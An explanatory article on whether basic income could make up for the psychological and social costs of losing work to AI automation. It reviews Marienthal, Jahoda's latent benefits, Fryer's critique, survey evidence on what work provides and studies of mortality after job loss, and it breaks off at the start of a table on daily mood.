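# Can Basic Income Make Up for the Loss of Work? The Social and Psychological Costs of Automation

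## What is basic income meant to do, and what is it said to leave undone?

Basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no duty to work. Thomas Paine proposed something similar in the 1790s, and Swiss voters rejected a national scheme in 2016. Supporters have usually presented it as a remedy for poverty. The leaders of several AI companies now discuss it because households will need an income that does not come from wages if machines come to do most paid work.

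Critics reply that a job gives people more than a wage. It also gives them a reason to leave the house at a set hour, colleagues, some standing with their neighbours and an employer who depends on them. A monthly payment might replace only the wage. Researchers can test this concern, at least in part, by studying people who already live without a job, including the unemployed, the retired and some recipients of experimental cash payments. But none of these groups lives in a society where basic income has replaced wages lost to automation, so the evidence is hard to apply and the terms need to be defined carefully.

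### What counts as a basic income

The Basic Income Earth Network, an international association of researchers and campaigners, defines basic income as a regular cash payment made to everyone individually, regardless of income or whether they work. Unemployment benefit does not meet this definition. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that American unemployment insurance depends on past employment, which is little help to people who have been out of work for a long time. A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman developed in the 1940s, comes closer. It tops up low incomes by an amount that shrinks as the recipient earns more. In *Beyond Redistribution*, the legal scholar Ava Liu traces the most common American version of basic income to the negative income tax.

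Most so-called basic income experiments are guaranteed income trials, which pay unconditional cash to a selected group for a limited time. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) describes an American trial in which the research organisation OpenResearch paid about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The payments were temporary, most of the recipients' friends and neighbours got nothing, and the local economy still had jobs. A trial like this can show what cash does for a poor person in a society where people still work, which is only part of what a basic income would do.

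Elon Musk's "universal high income" is harder to define. Hilotin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that at a White House event on 29 September 2026, Musk predicted an "age of abundance" in which people would have something more substantial than a basic income. In that account, the high income consists largely of cheap goods and services from robots, including better medical care than anyone can buy today. But *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes a post in which Musk wrote of "checks issued by the Federal government", which sounds like a larger basic income. Under either description, a higher standard of living would not answer the critics if they are right that money cannot buy what is missing.

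Supporters want basic income to do several things. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, separates a narrow aim, a safety net for a time when fewer people can find paid work, from a broader one, in which nobody's security depends entirely on having a job and everyone shares in what AI produces. On the broader view, the money would also support unpaid care and community work. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, argues that consumers get their purchasing power from wages, so if wages disappear, businesses will run short of customers unless people receive money some other way. How to fund a basic income is a large, separate dispute. If funded, it would serve most of these aims almost by definition, but the aims don't include giving people purpose or status.

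### Obsolescence of labour

An unemployed person ordinarily has skills that some employer will pay for, and can return to work by searching, moving, retraining or waiting out a recession. Obsolescence of labour, by contrast, is a lasting state in which the market pays little or nothing for what a person can do.

At the White House, Musk cited as a precedent the buildings full of human "computers" who calculated bank interest and scientific results by hand until electronic machines did it faster. That occupation vanished, but the people in it could still sell their care with figures, or just their time, to somebody else. Labour as a whole becomes obsolete only when machines also do the other jobs people could move to, for less than a person can live on. A six-month benefit or a retraining course makes sense for someone between jobs, but much less sense for someone who has no job to move to.

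### The critics' argument in four premises

Put in order, the case against relying on basic income runs like this:

1. Paid work supplies goods other than money, among them purpose, status, a structure for the day, company, and the influence that comes with being needed.
2. Automation that makes people's labour obsolete takes those goods away along with the wage.
3. Cash does not supply them.
4. People who have the cash but no job will not find enough of them unaided.

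If all four premises are true, a basic income makes up for only part of the loss of work. The psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the best-known account of the goods in premise 1, and few people on either side of the debate deny that these goods exist.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Premise 3 is nearly true if it means that nobody can buy esteem directly, but doubtful if it means that money has no effect, since money can also pay the bus fare to choir practice or free an afternoon to coach a football team. Much therefore depends on how many people would do such things, and whether doing them would give people enough purpose and standing. In Basic Income Today's *AI is coming for our jobs!*, the economist Loek Groot assumes that some people have good alternatives to work, and asks why they should not have the chance to take them.

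Premise 2 also has a weakness. Part of a job's status comes from the social norm that able adults should have one. That norm might fade if jobs became scarce for everyone, but it might also last a generation longer than the jobs, and that generation would feel its full effect.

Critics who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it, and often move between them. The modest conclusion is that basic income is insufficient and should be paid alongside other measures. Others write as if it were useless, but the four premises don't show this, because none of them counts against the value of the money itself, which people without a wage need for rent and food.

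A critic who argues that basic income is harmful has to show that people would be worse off with it than without it, or than under an alternative it crowds out. That requires a further premise about cause and effect, such as that the payment tempts people out of jobs that were doing them good, lets governments give up on employment, or encourages firms to automate faster because the state will look after the people they dismiss. A trial that compares recipients with non-recipients can detect people leaving good jobs, but not changes in what governments and firms do, because those changes would affect both groups.

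### From Keynes to the AI companies

John Maynard Keynes raised this worry in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". He imagined a society that had solved scarcity and warned that mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". As a stopgap, he suggested sharing out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies his warning to AI.

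It is no longer safe to assume that automation will spare the work people would miss. People long answered Keynes with the reassurance that machines mostly took dull jobs, and O'Neill and colleagues tested whether this still holds. They scored 417 occupations for job satisfaction and meaning, using surveys from the pay-data company Payscale, and compared the scores with two estimates of each occupation's exposure to automation. With the 2013 estimate, the more automatable jobs were less satisfying. With the 2023 estimate, which takes in large language models (the technology behind AI chatbots), the relationship weakens or even reverses, and the exposed occupations include teachers, therapists and senior executives. Exposure means only that a machine might do the tasks, not that anyone has lost a job.

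They conclude that basic income would give financial security but risks creating a "meaning vacuum". They would rather spend the gains from AI on a job guarantee, a public promise of a paid job to anyone in a defined group who wants one. But they still list basic income among their responses to the replacement of human labour, so they come closer to calling it insufficient than "meaning vacuum" suggests.

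Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was once enthusiastic about basic income but has shifted further than most. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Theo Von, he said of simply sending people monthly cheques, "I don't think it actually would be good for people", which comes close to saying they would do harm (quoted in Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*). He said he would want an ownership share in what AI creates, so as to feel part of it. In an interview with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, which Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates to 30 April 2026, Altman said he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as before. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, sums up his newer view as the much weaker claim that fixed cash payments *alone*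 are not enough. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund earlier in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

Knight quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as writing that if AI permanently drives down the demand for labour, the response will probably have to include "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". Knight also reports that Musk expects work to become optional within 20 years, and perhaps within 10.

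Advocates of basic income acknowledge limits that their opponents tend to overlook. Mureithi, who writes for the Basic Income Earth Network, says outright that it is no substitute for meaningful employment, good public services, or education. The two sides still disagree about what should come first.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that the goal should be full employment. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) complains that Silicon Valley pitched basic income as a way to "accept and cope with" permanently higher joblessness and ignored the dignity of work. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, now heads RAISE US, an initiative on the AI economy that Altman, Microsoft and Anthropic have funded. She went further and likened basic income to "the end of America", according to City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*.

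Liu grants that the payments would help people who lose income. Her objection, which has little to do with purpose, is that they leave control of the technology where it was, and that firms may automate more aggressively once they know the state will compensate the people they displace. Mureithi shares some of this suspicion and warns against a payment that buys public acceptance of disruption while ownership stays in a few hands.

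### How much work might disappear

Some of this disagreement is about forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. On jobs, it found 66 optimistic conclusions and 36 pessimistic ones. It then paired optimists with pessimists and tested whether one person could hold both conclusions. Only 869 of 2,358 pairs, about 37%, contradicted each other. The differences came mainly from beliefs about causes and about the future. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will concentrate and whether displacement will correct itself without policy. They also weigh change against stability differently. One podcast's guests don't represent the public, but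 the finding is a good reason to specify the forecast before arguing about the remedy. Three scenarios cover most of the range of forecasts.

The mildest scenario is uneven displacement, in which AI takes jobs in some trades and places while most adults go on working. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who supports basic income, tells Basic Income Today that people who lose a job to AI will not necessarily stay jobless. He says they move into worse-paid work, and he fears that this crowding will lower wages there. Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, similarly forecasts that Germany will lose about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and perhaps gain as many, though the same people will not always be able to fill them. Losses could also be uneven between countries. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, points to Kenya, India, Nigeria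 and the Philippines, where many people do outsourced customer service and data work.

Under widespread displacement, a large share of adults cannot earn a living by working, but some jobs remain and people compete for them. Amodei's condition describes roughly this case. Far too many people would be jobless to be seen as unlucky exceptions, and they would still live among people with careers.

In the extreme case, there is almost no market demand for human labour. Musk's optional work is one example. Another is the expectation, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to many AI researchers, that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do almost any intellectual task a person can) would rapidly replace workers, especially in combination with robots. Economists mostly forecast smaller effects, and O'Neill and colleagues say much of the difference arises because few economists assume such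 AI will exist. Existing research on joblessness comes from societies where most adults of working age had jobs or could expect one, so it applies best to uneven displacement and least to a world where hardly anyone is employed.

Measured displacement so far is small, even compared with the mildest scenario. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted 87,000 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI between January and May 2026. That is about one job in 1,800, given that around 160 million people work in the United States. The count is a poor guide to which scenario is coming, because it could be too low or too high. The Meridian's *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (2026) notes that it covers only what companies disclosed and misses roles that they quietly restructured. But employers can also blame AI for cuts they would have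 made anyway, and nobody has subtracted the jobs that AI created. The count also stops in May, and AI systems have improved a good deal since then.

### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers have no obsolete workforce to study, so they study people who are out of work today for other reasons, and they measure three kinds of wellbeing. Affective wellbeing is how good or bad people feel from moment to moment. Evaluative wellbeing is how satisfied they are with their life as a whole. Sense of purpose is the feeling that one's life is meaningful and directed at something, which is part of what psychologists call eudaimonic wellbeing. A person can score high on one of these and low on another. A night nurse, for example, may feel worn out for most of a shift and still be sure that the work matters. So a study showing that cash makes people calmer does not refute a critic who was talking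 about purpose. The clearest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who gets the payment. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so if the gap between their averages later is too large to be luck, the payment must have caused it. Questionnaires differ from study to study, so researchers divide that gap by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has an SD of 2 points, a gain of 0.4 points is an effect of 0.2 SD, which would move someone from the exact middle of the group to a place above about 58% of it.

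## What does paid work give people besides money?

### Marienthal

Much of the argument that work provides more than money goes back to Marienthal, an Austrian village about 20 miles southeast of Vienna that grew up around a textile mill. The mill closed at the start of the Great Depression, and the village had no other large employer. According to Nathan Marcus, Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to settle a debate about whether long unemployment makes workers apathetic or revolutionary. A team from Vienna led by Paul Lazarsfeld studied it from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*.

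By then only about one family in five had anyone in regular work. Three quarters lived on very low unemployment payments. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel noted in *Marienthal* (1933) that when a dog disappeared, its owner no longer bothered to report it, presumably because somebody had eaten it. According to Lazarsfeld, the team asked each household what it needed most and ran sewing and gymnastics classes to get to know people. They also collected library records and had villagers fill in sheets showing how they spent each day.

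The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed fewer library books and read the newspaper less carefully, if at all. Clubs declined, except for a few that offered members a financial advantage, such as the cycling club, which provided insurance. One researcher noticed that men walked down the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often. The team confirmed this by secretly timing people with a stopwatch. The researchers concluded that the women were unpaid but not really unemployed, since running a household still filled their day.

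So the answer to Bauer's question was apathy. Its cause is much harder to identify, because the village lost its work and its wages together. The team sorted about a hundred families into four attitudes (unbroken, resigned, in despair and apathetic) and found that attitude followed income closely. An unbroken family might have 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while families in despair or apathy had roughly 19 to 25. The women were as poor as the men but walked faster, which hints that having something to do also mattered, though walking speed is weak evidence of anyone's state of mind.

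Jahoda returned to the village in late 1933, when the new authoritarian government was forcing unemployed people into a work service. She defended the scheme, although she opposed almost everything else the government did. "Only the provision of any work", she wrote, could counter the resignation. Almost ninety years later, the village hosted a job guarantee experiment.

### Jahoda's five latent benefits

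Jahoda turned these observations into a theory around 1980. She borrowed the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between an institution's manifest functions, which people intend, and its latent functions, which arise as by-products. Income is the manifest benefit of work. Jahoda named five latent benefits and argued that each meets a deep psychological need, so people who go without them suffer. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) describe all five in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*.

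Most accounts put time structure first. From early childhood, schools and then employers set people's schedules, and Jahoda thought most adults never learn to set their own. The Marienthal team used the phrase "tragic gift" for the free time people have after losing a job.

Jahoda used "social contact" to mean regular dealings with people outside the family. She thought these mattered even to someone with a happy home, because colleagues and customers broaden a person's experience in ways relatives cannot.

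Collective purpose is the sense of being useful to others and of taking part in something larger than one's life. Jahoda believed people can find some of it in almost any job. A bus driver, for instance, takes a few hundred people to their jobs.

Status means being valued by the people nearby and by society at large. Here too she set a low standard, holding that almost any job brings more respect than unemployment does.

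Activity is the least obvious of the five because it sounds like time structure. A widower who walks his dog at seven and watches the news at ten has a fixed timetable but little to do in between. Jahoda assumed that people become idle unless someone else sets them goals, as an employer does every day.

Jahoda accepted that hobbies, religion and voluntary work provide some of these things, but doubted that they provide enough, or regularly enough, because people aren't compelled to do them. People who need a wage go to work even when they would rather not, but they can skip choir practice. This is a problem for basic income even where jobs still exist, because a payment large enough to live on weakens the pressure that, in her account, gets people out of the house.

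The claim that almost any job provides the latent benefits Jahoda listed is less convincing. In *Is Any Job Better Than No Job?*, Beck, Warren and Lyonette (2024) argue that workers with too few hours, unpredictable shifts or jobs that don't use their skills can miss several of these benefits at once. For example, a rota that changes every week provides little time structure.

### Fryer's reply: poverty does the damage

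The psychologist David Fryer thought Jahoda was wrong about why unemployment hurts. In his agency restriction model, it hurts mainly because it makes people poor, and poverty stops them from acting on their plans or looking ahead. Someone who does not know whether they can pay the rent in March will not sign up for a course that starts in April. They may look idle and aimless, as the men of Marienthal did, but their problem is a lack of money and of control over the future, and a job is only one way to get those.

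The two theories lead to different expectations about basic income. Suppose a woman's labour becomes obsolete and the state pays her an income for life. If Jahoda is right, the payment replaces the manifest benefit of work but not the five latent ones, so much of the harm remains. If Fryer is right, most of the harm goes away, provided the payment is high enough to end her poverty and secure enough to plan around. A guaranteed income trial is a weak test of Fryer's view because participants know when the money will stop.

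Jahoda's theory holds that people work largely for reasons other than pay, so Paul and colleagues also predict that a basic income would lead few of them to quit. If the theory is right, a basic income is also unlikely to make up for the loss of work.

Peter Creed and Shannon Macintyre tested the two theories against each other on 248 unemployed Australians. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by four Google DeepMind researchers (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), reports that the study found some support for both. Financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing, which favours Fryer, but status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, while social contact and activity did not.

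### What the pooled studies found

A sample of 248 is small, and earlier studies had disagreed about which of Jahoda's benefits matter. A meta-analysis by Paul and colleagues combined the results of 106 studies published between 1980 and 2019, most of them from Australia, North America and western Europe.

They first checked whether people with jobs have more of the latent benefits than unemployed people, students, homemakers and retired people. Comparing them only with unemployed people isn't enough, because unemployed people want a job, cannot get one and may feel ashamed of it. If employment itself supplies the benefits, people who are outside the labour force by choice should also have less of them. The gaps below are in standard deviations (SD).

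| Group | How far below employed people, all five latent benefits combined | Where the gap is clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 0.61 | Status (0.94), time structure (0.59) |
| Retired people | 0.70 | Social contact (1.05), activity (0.97) |
| Homemakers | 0.25, which could be chance | None |
| Students | 0.18 | Time structure (0.38), collective purpose (0.36) |

Retired people lack the latent benefits almost as much as unemployed people do. Their gap in the table is slightly larger, but when Paul and colleagues compared the two groups directly, in a smaller set of studies, retired people scored 0.17 SD higher. The similarity between the groups supports Jahoda's claim that employment is the main source of these benefits. But if the benefits are psychological necessities, as her theory holds, retired people should be miserable, and most are satisfied with their lives. Status may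 partly explain this, since retired people trail employed people by only 0.16 SD on it, compared with 0.94 SD for unemployed people.

Homemakers are the other group that fits Jahoda's theory poorly. Paul and colleagues suggest that many of them are on a break from a job they expect to return to, and still draw status and purpose from it. That may be true of parents on leave, but a simpler explanation is that running a household provides some of the benefits of paid work directly, as the Marienthal team concluded about the women there. The estimate is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

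The second part of the meta-analysis found that people with more of these benefits have better mental health. Differences in the five latent benefits and in people's financial situations together accounted statistically for 19% of the variation in mental health scores. The rest reflects other things, such as illness, temperament, marriage, luck and measurement error. The 19% is a respectable figure for a questionnaire about work but a modest one for a theory about basic human needs, and it includes the contribution of money.

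Money was the best predictor of mental health. Among people who were alike on the other five measures, someone one standard deviation better off financially had mental health about 0.20 standard deviations better. The figures were 0.16 for collective purpose, 0.15 for time structure, 0.13 for status, 0.05 for social contact and 0.03 for activity. Jahoda had thought that modern welfare states had made poverty a minor part of the harm of unemployment, but Paul and colleagues say she was too optimistic. Cash would improve people's finances, the strongest predictor, but three others are nearly as strong.

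A second meta-analysis from the same year, *The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon and colleagues, 2023), had similar results. It pooled data on 69,723 people and found that money and all five latent benefits went along with less distress and more satisfaction with life. Money had an especially strong link to life satisfaction. Only money, collective purpose and status helped explain why employed people are more satisfied than unemployed people.

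### What correlations cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and cause could run the other way. Depression makes it hard to get up, see friends or feel useful, so it may be the reason a man reports an empty week. A long illness can both put someone out of work and lower their mood. And people in a low mood tend to give more negative answers to every question, which would make the measures correlate even if neither affected the other.

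The results also depend on the questionnaire. Psychologists use two main questionnaires to measure the latent benefits, and Paul and colleagues found a correlation between status and mental health of 0.44 with one and 0.17 with the other. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but the effects remained after they corrected for this.

In *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, Bähr, Batinic and Collischon (2022) used a much better sample than most, with 9,303 people in Germany. The six measures accounted for about 70% of the link between unemployment and poorer wellbeing, and financial strain again mattered most. But the data came from a single year, and they warn against treating the result as causal. They cite one study that surveyed about 1,000 people six times. Those who found a job gained latent benefits, and their distress then fell.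 That order makes it more likely that the benefits reduce distress, though people who are already recovering may also be more likely to get hired.

Even if it were proven that losing these benefits through unemployment affects people, that would not show that they must get them from a job. Bähr and colleagues point to studies in Germany and Britain in which people who took up volunteering gained some of them.

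### Does work supply company?

Researchers disagree most about the benefit of social contact. Paul and colleagues found that employed people have 0.39 standard deviations more of it than unemployed people. Chan and colleagues deny that it is an independent benefit of work, citing surveys across Europe in which unemployed people saw friends and family about as often as anyone else, and in some cases were more likely to be among the most sociable. Unemployed people did give up clubs and expensive evenings out, but apparently because they were short of money. If so, a basic income would restore much of their social life.

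Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as social contact. Jahoda meant contact beyond the family, with the range of people a workplace brings together. An unemployed woman who sees her sister and two jobless friends every day would count as sociable in the European surveys, but she would lack the kind of contact Jahoda meant. Chan and colleagues themselves cite research in which unemployed people mixed mostly with others who were out of work.

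Poverty also cannot easily explain why retired people, who report much better finances than the unemployed, report slightly less social contact. Age, bereavement and poor health may explain it. Still, social contact seems to matter less than its reputation suggests, because it added little to the prediction of mental health once the other five benefits were known.

In the German data, people in part-time work and in "minijobs", which then paid at most €450 a month, reported the most social contact. Among people with jobs, purpose, contact and status varied little with hours worked. Sharing a small amount of work among many people might therefore preserve many of these benefits, if the pattern reflects the hours themselves and not the kind of person who chooses them.

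### How much people would need to be paid to quit

Unlike these studies, *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) tried to measure how much people value the non-financial benefits of a job compared with money. Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, worked with the polling organisation More in Common to survey 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The survey ran online, so the Indian respondents were mostly urban graduates.

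Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers into four profiles by what they rated most important in their working life. A third were Intrinsic, putting purpose, learning or contributing to society first. Another 26% were Transactional, putting pay and benefits first, while 23% were Community-oriented and 17% were Status-Driven. The shares barely changed with income. Americans were the most likely to be Transactional, at 38%, compared with 19% of Danes.

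That leaves 74% with a profile other than pay, a figure that critics of basic income will want to quote. But about a third of these workers gave their top rating to more than one thing, and Jacobs broke ties in favour of the rarer choice, usually purpose or company over pay. So the 74% rated something else at least as highly as money, but not necessarily higher. They were also rating what matters to them, which their jobs may or may not provide.

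The more revealing question was whether people would leave their job for a guaranteed income. Offers rose from 60% to 120% of their current salary in ten-point steps, and people would keep their healthcare, pension and paid leave. A slight majority would quit for 80% of their salary or less, and about 75% for their full salary or less, but 20% refused even 120%. The median answer was 70% of salary among people who accepted an offer, and 80% when those who refused every offer are included.

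Jacobs describes the choice with a simple model. Call a person's pay M and the non-monetary value of having the job N_W. If they leave, they get a payment T and whatever non-monetary value life outside the job has, N_NW. Let α be the value to them of one more unit of money. The lowest payment they would accept, T*, is the one that makes the two options equal:

αM + N_W = αT* + N_NW, so T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α

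The last term is what the job is worth to them apart from the pay. Suppose two people each earn 50,000 a year. One would quit for 40,000, so she values the job, apart from the pay, at minus 10,000. The other refuses 60,000, the highest offer, so he values it at more than 10,000, but we can't tell how much more.

The first person can benefit from her work and still have a negative figure, because the figure combines everything good about the job with everything bad about it, including the commute, the tiredness and the hours she would rather spend elsewhere. Purpose and company could be worth 15,000 a year to her, but the figure would still be negative if she valued the drawbacks at minus 25,000.

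The profiles predicted the answers only weakly. Intrinsic workers were the most reluctant to leave. When Jacobs included people who refused every offer, the median Intrinsic worker wanted 90% of salary to quit, and 23% of the group refused even 120%. After he adjusted for income, occupation and other differences, Intrinsic workers wanted only about two to six percentage points more than Transactional workers, or roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year on a typical American salary of $60,000. Contrary to his prediction, Status-Driven workers accepted the least. Among Transactional workers, 14% also turned down 120% of their salary, even though they said they did their job mainly for the money. They may value something the questionnaire missed, or some may distrust an offer of money for nothing.

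Someone might also refuse because they hope for a promotion, since the offer was tied to current pay. Jacobs checked this, and it probably explains little, because workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, accepted the lowest offers.

### What people would do with their time

Jacobs also asked people how they would spend their time if they were made redundant and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities. Among Transactional workers, 79% chose rest, hobbies or travel, and he describes them as people who would in effect retire. But 46% of them chose volunteering or caring for family, and 39% chose paid work or starting a business. The corresponding figures for Intrinsic workers were 57% and 46%. Status-Driven workers were the most likely to choose paid work or starting a business, at 55%.

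So the profiles differ less than their names imply, and around half of every group expects to do something for other people. If they followed through, that would cast some doubt on the critics' claim that people will not find enough purpose on their own. But good intentions about free time are easy to state, and the men of Marienthal might have given the same answers in 1928, before they lost their jobs.

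### Do the answers weaken the critics' case?

Three quarters of workers say they would leave their jobs if they could keep their present salary, and the median worker would leave for less. These workers think they would be better off, which weakens the claim that money cannot make up for a job. Jacobs concludes that basic income is necessary but insufficient. His evidence that it is insufficient comes mainly from the fifth of workers who refused every offer, a large minority.

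Still, even the lowest offer was generous, at 60% of salary, or $36,000 a year for an American earning $60,000. The OpenResearch trial paid $12,000 a year, and the survey didn't test whether people would feel compensated by a payment of that size.

Jacobs also asked about leaving the present job, and he explains the low price that Status-Driven workers accept by suggesting that many would use the money to move to something better. People who felt confident of finding another good job also accepted less. For these workers, the question measured attachment to one employer, whereas obsolescence would take away the other employers too. Respondents would also be leaving by choice, in a society where work was still available if they regretted it. Nobody actually had to quit, so the answers are guesses about a life that most of them had never tried.

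The 75% is not a forecast of how many workers would quit if they had a basic income, because the offer required people to give up their jobs and a basic income does not. Someone earning 50,000 who is offered 40,000 to quit would lose 10,000 by leaving. With a basic income of 40,000, she could keep her job and have 90,000 before tax, so leaving would cost her the full 50,000. Far fewer people would quit on those terms. Most lottery winners, who face a choice more like this one, keep working.

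The same feature makes the survey more useful for understanding obsolescence. People whose labour has lost its market value cannot add a wage to the payment, so they have to compare life with a job to life on the payment alone, much as Jacobs's respondents did. On that comparison, a payment close to their old salary would satisfy most of them but leave a substantial minority worse off, even before considering that they did not choose to stop working.

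### Political reactions

Jacobs also asked what work provides besides money because earlier research had linked automation to support for right-wing populist parties, and welfare payments did not seem to prevent that support. One explanation is that the payments replace lost income but not lost standing or purpose. If so, people who value work for reasons other than pay should react more strongly to the threat of AI.

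The results only partly support this idea. Support for right-wing or populist parties did not differ between the profiles, and workers who expected AI to replace them were not reliably more likely to favour such parties. Transactional workers were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to their country's politics. In Britain, where the survey included extra questions, they also leaned furthest left on economics.

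Jacobs first measured threat by whether people expected AI to take their own job. Those who did were, if anything, less pessimistic about AI's political effects. He then used expected harm to jobs in the person's industry instead. Each SD of expected harm went with about 0.5 SD more pessimism among the three non-monetary profiles, compared with 0.41 SD among Transactional workers. The gap is small, and it appeared only after he changed the measure. In Britain, workers who expected such harm were also more likely to call the political and economic system rigged, but this was about as true of those who work mainly for money as of everyone else.

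## How does losing work harm people, and how much of the harm is lost income?

Surveys that ask people to imagine life without a job cannot show what happens to those who lose one. Comparing unemployed people with workers is not enough either, because poor health can cause job loss as well as result from it. Lawes and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that people who later became unemployed were already less satisfied with their lives years earlier.

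### Evidence from plant closures

When a whole plant closes, even its healthiest and most reliable workers lose their jobs. A closure is therefore a rough substitute for an experiment, because a worker's own health did not cause the dismissal. Kuhn, Lalive and Zweimüller (2009) used Austrian closures for this reason in *The Public Health Costs of Job Loss*. However, failing plants may employ different sorts of people from thriving ones, so researchers have to choose the comparison group carefully.

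Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, followed 33,070 men in Denmark whose plants closed between 1986 and 2002. All had full-time private-sector jobs and a steady work record. The comparison group, about 630,000 observations, came from plants that were not shrinking. To give more weight to comparison men who resembled those who lost their jobs, Browning and Heinesen used each man's background to estimate the probability p that he worked at a plant about to close, then weighted each comparison man by p/(1 − p). A comparison man with a 20% probability counts as 0.25 of a person, and one with a 5% probability counts as about 0.05.

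Chan and colleagues report that, in the published version of the study, mortality was 79% higher in the year of displacement and 11% higher after 20 years. If 2 in 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, a 79% increase means that between 3 and 4 would. The 11% is easy to misread as the excess in the twentieth year alone. In the working paper, where the estimates differ slightly, mortality was 36% higher over the first four years, 17% higher over the first ten and 10% higher over the first twenty. Each of these figures covers the whole period, so the excess in the second decade alone must have been below 10%.

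Even so, mortality did not later fall below normal, as it would have if the closures had only hastened the deaths of men who were already frail. The extra deaths came from circulatory disease, suicide, traffic accidents, alcohol and mental illness. The effect on suicide and suicide attempts was concentrated in the first three years. Browning and Heinesen found no effect on cancer, which is reassuring about the method because a rise soon after a closure would have suggested that the men were less healthy to begin with.

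The early rise in deaths also appears in other countries. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50–100% higher in the year after displacement. Twenty years later, their annual risk of death was still 10–15% higher. If this increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. But a Swedish study reviewed by Browning and Heinesen found extra deaths only in the first four years, so the long-term increase is less certain than the early one.

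The Danish and Pennsylvanian results apply to men with stable careers, who may take dismissal harder than people used to changing jobs. *Losing Heart* (Black, Devereux and Salvanes, 2012) covered both men and women in Norway and found that displacement worsened heart health in both sexes, largely because people smoked more.

### Does the damage last after people find work again?

Economists call it scarring when someone's wellbeing stays lower after they return to work. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. Life satisfaction dropped sharply when people became unemployed and then rose, but on average it did not fully recover, even among those who found jobs.

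An average can mislead if people react very differently. The psychologists Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno reanalysed the same data with a model that identifies distinct patterns of response, and concluded that most people cope well and report few long-term effects, according to Live Science's *Unemployment Has Little Long-Term Effect on Mental Health*. If so, the average scar reflects a large and lasting fall for a minority rather than a small permanent loss for everyone, which would call for help aimed at the people who don't recover.

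Newer studies still disagree about scarring. Chan and colleagues describe an American study that used updated methods and found no scarring, and a later German study that found scarring with the same methods. The German study, *Subjective Well-Being Scarring Through Unemployment* by Eberl, Collischon and Wolbring (2023), found lower life satisfaction at least five years after re-employment, in both men and women and after both short and long spells of unemployment. Repeated unemployment accounted for much of the effect, according to *Unemployment has a lasting negative effect on mental health* (2022), a summary from the researchers' university, FAU.

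Death rates also seem to rise with repeated layoffs. Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, tracked 7,234 Americans. Compared with people who had never been laid off, those laid off once had about 19 more deaths per 10,000 people per year, and those laid off two or more times had about 33 more. The estimates are imprecise, and because the study counts every kind of layoff, people in poor health may have been more likely to lose their jobs.

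Part of the scar may be justified worry about work, if one dismissal makes the next more likely. Hetschko and Knabe tested this by following unemployed Germans into retirement, when job prospects no longer matter. A scar remained among people who first became unemployed directly before they retired, but not among those who had also been unemployed earlier. So for many people the lasting harm probably comes from insecurity in the labour market, which a dependable income for life could reduce.

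If labour became obsolete, people who lost their jobs would not go back to work at all. The more relevant finding for them is that unemployment harms wellbeing more the longer it lasts, which Chan and colleagues conclude from studies that follow people over time. Those studies cover people who were still looking for a job. Someone who has stopped expecting one might adapt better, or might give up altogether.

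### Ordinary days and unsatisfying lives

Unemployment has surprisingly little effect on people's average daily mood. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region in 2008. Each person reconstructed the previous day activity by activity and rated four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings during each activity from 0 to 10. They calculated net affect for each activity, which is the average pleasant score minus the average unpleasant score, and weighted it by the activity's share of waking time.

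| Measure | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
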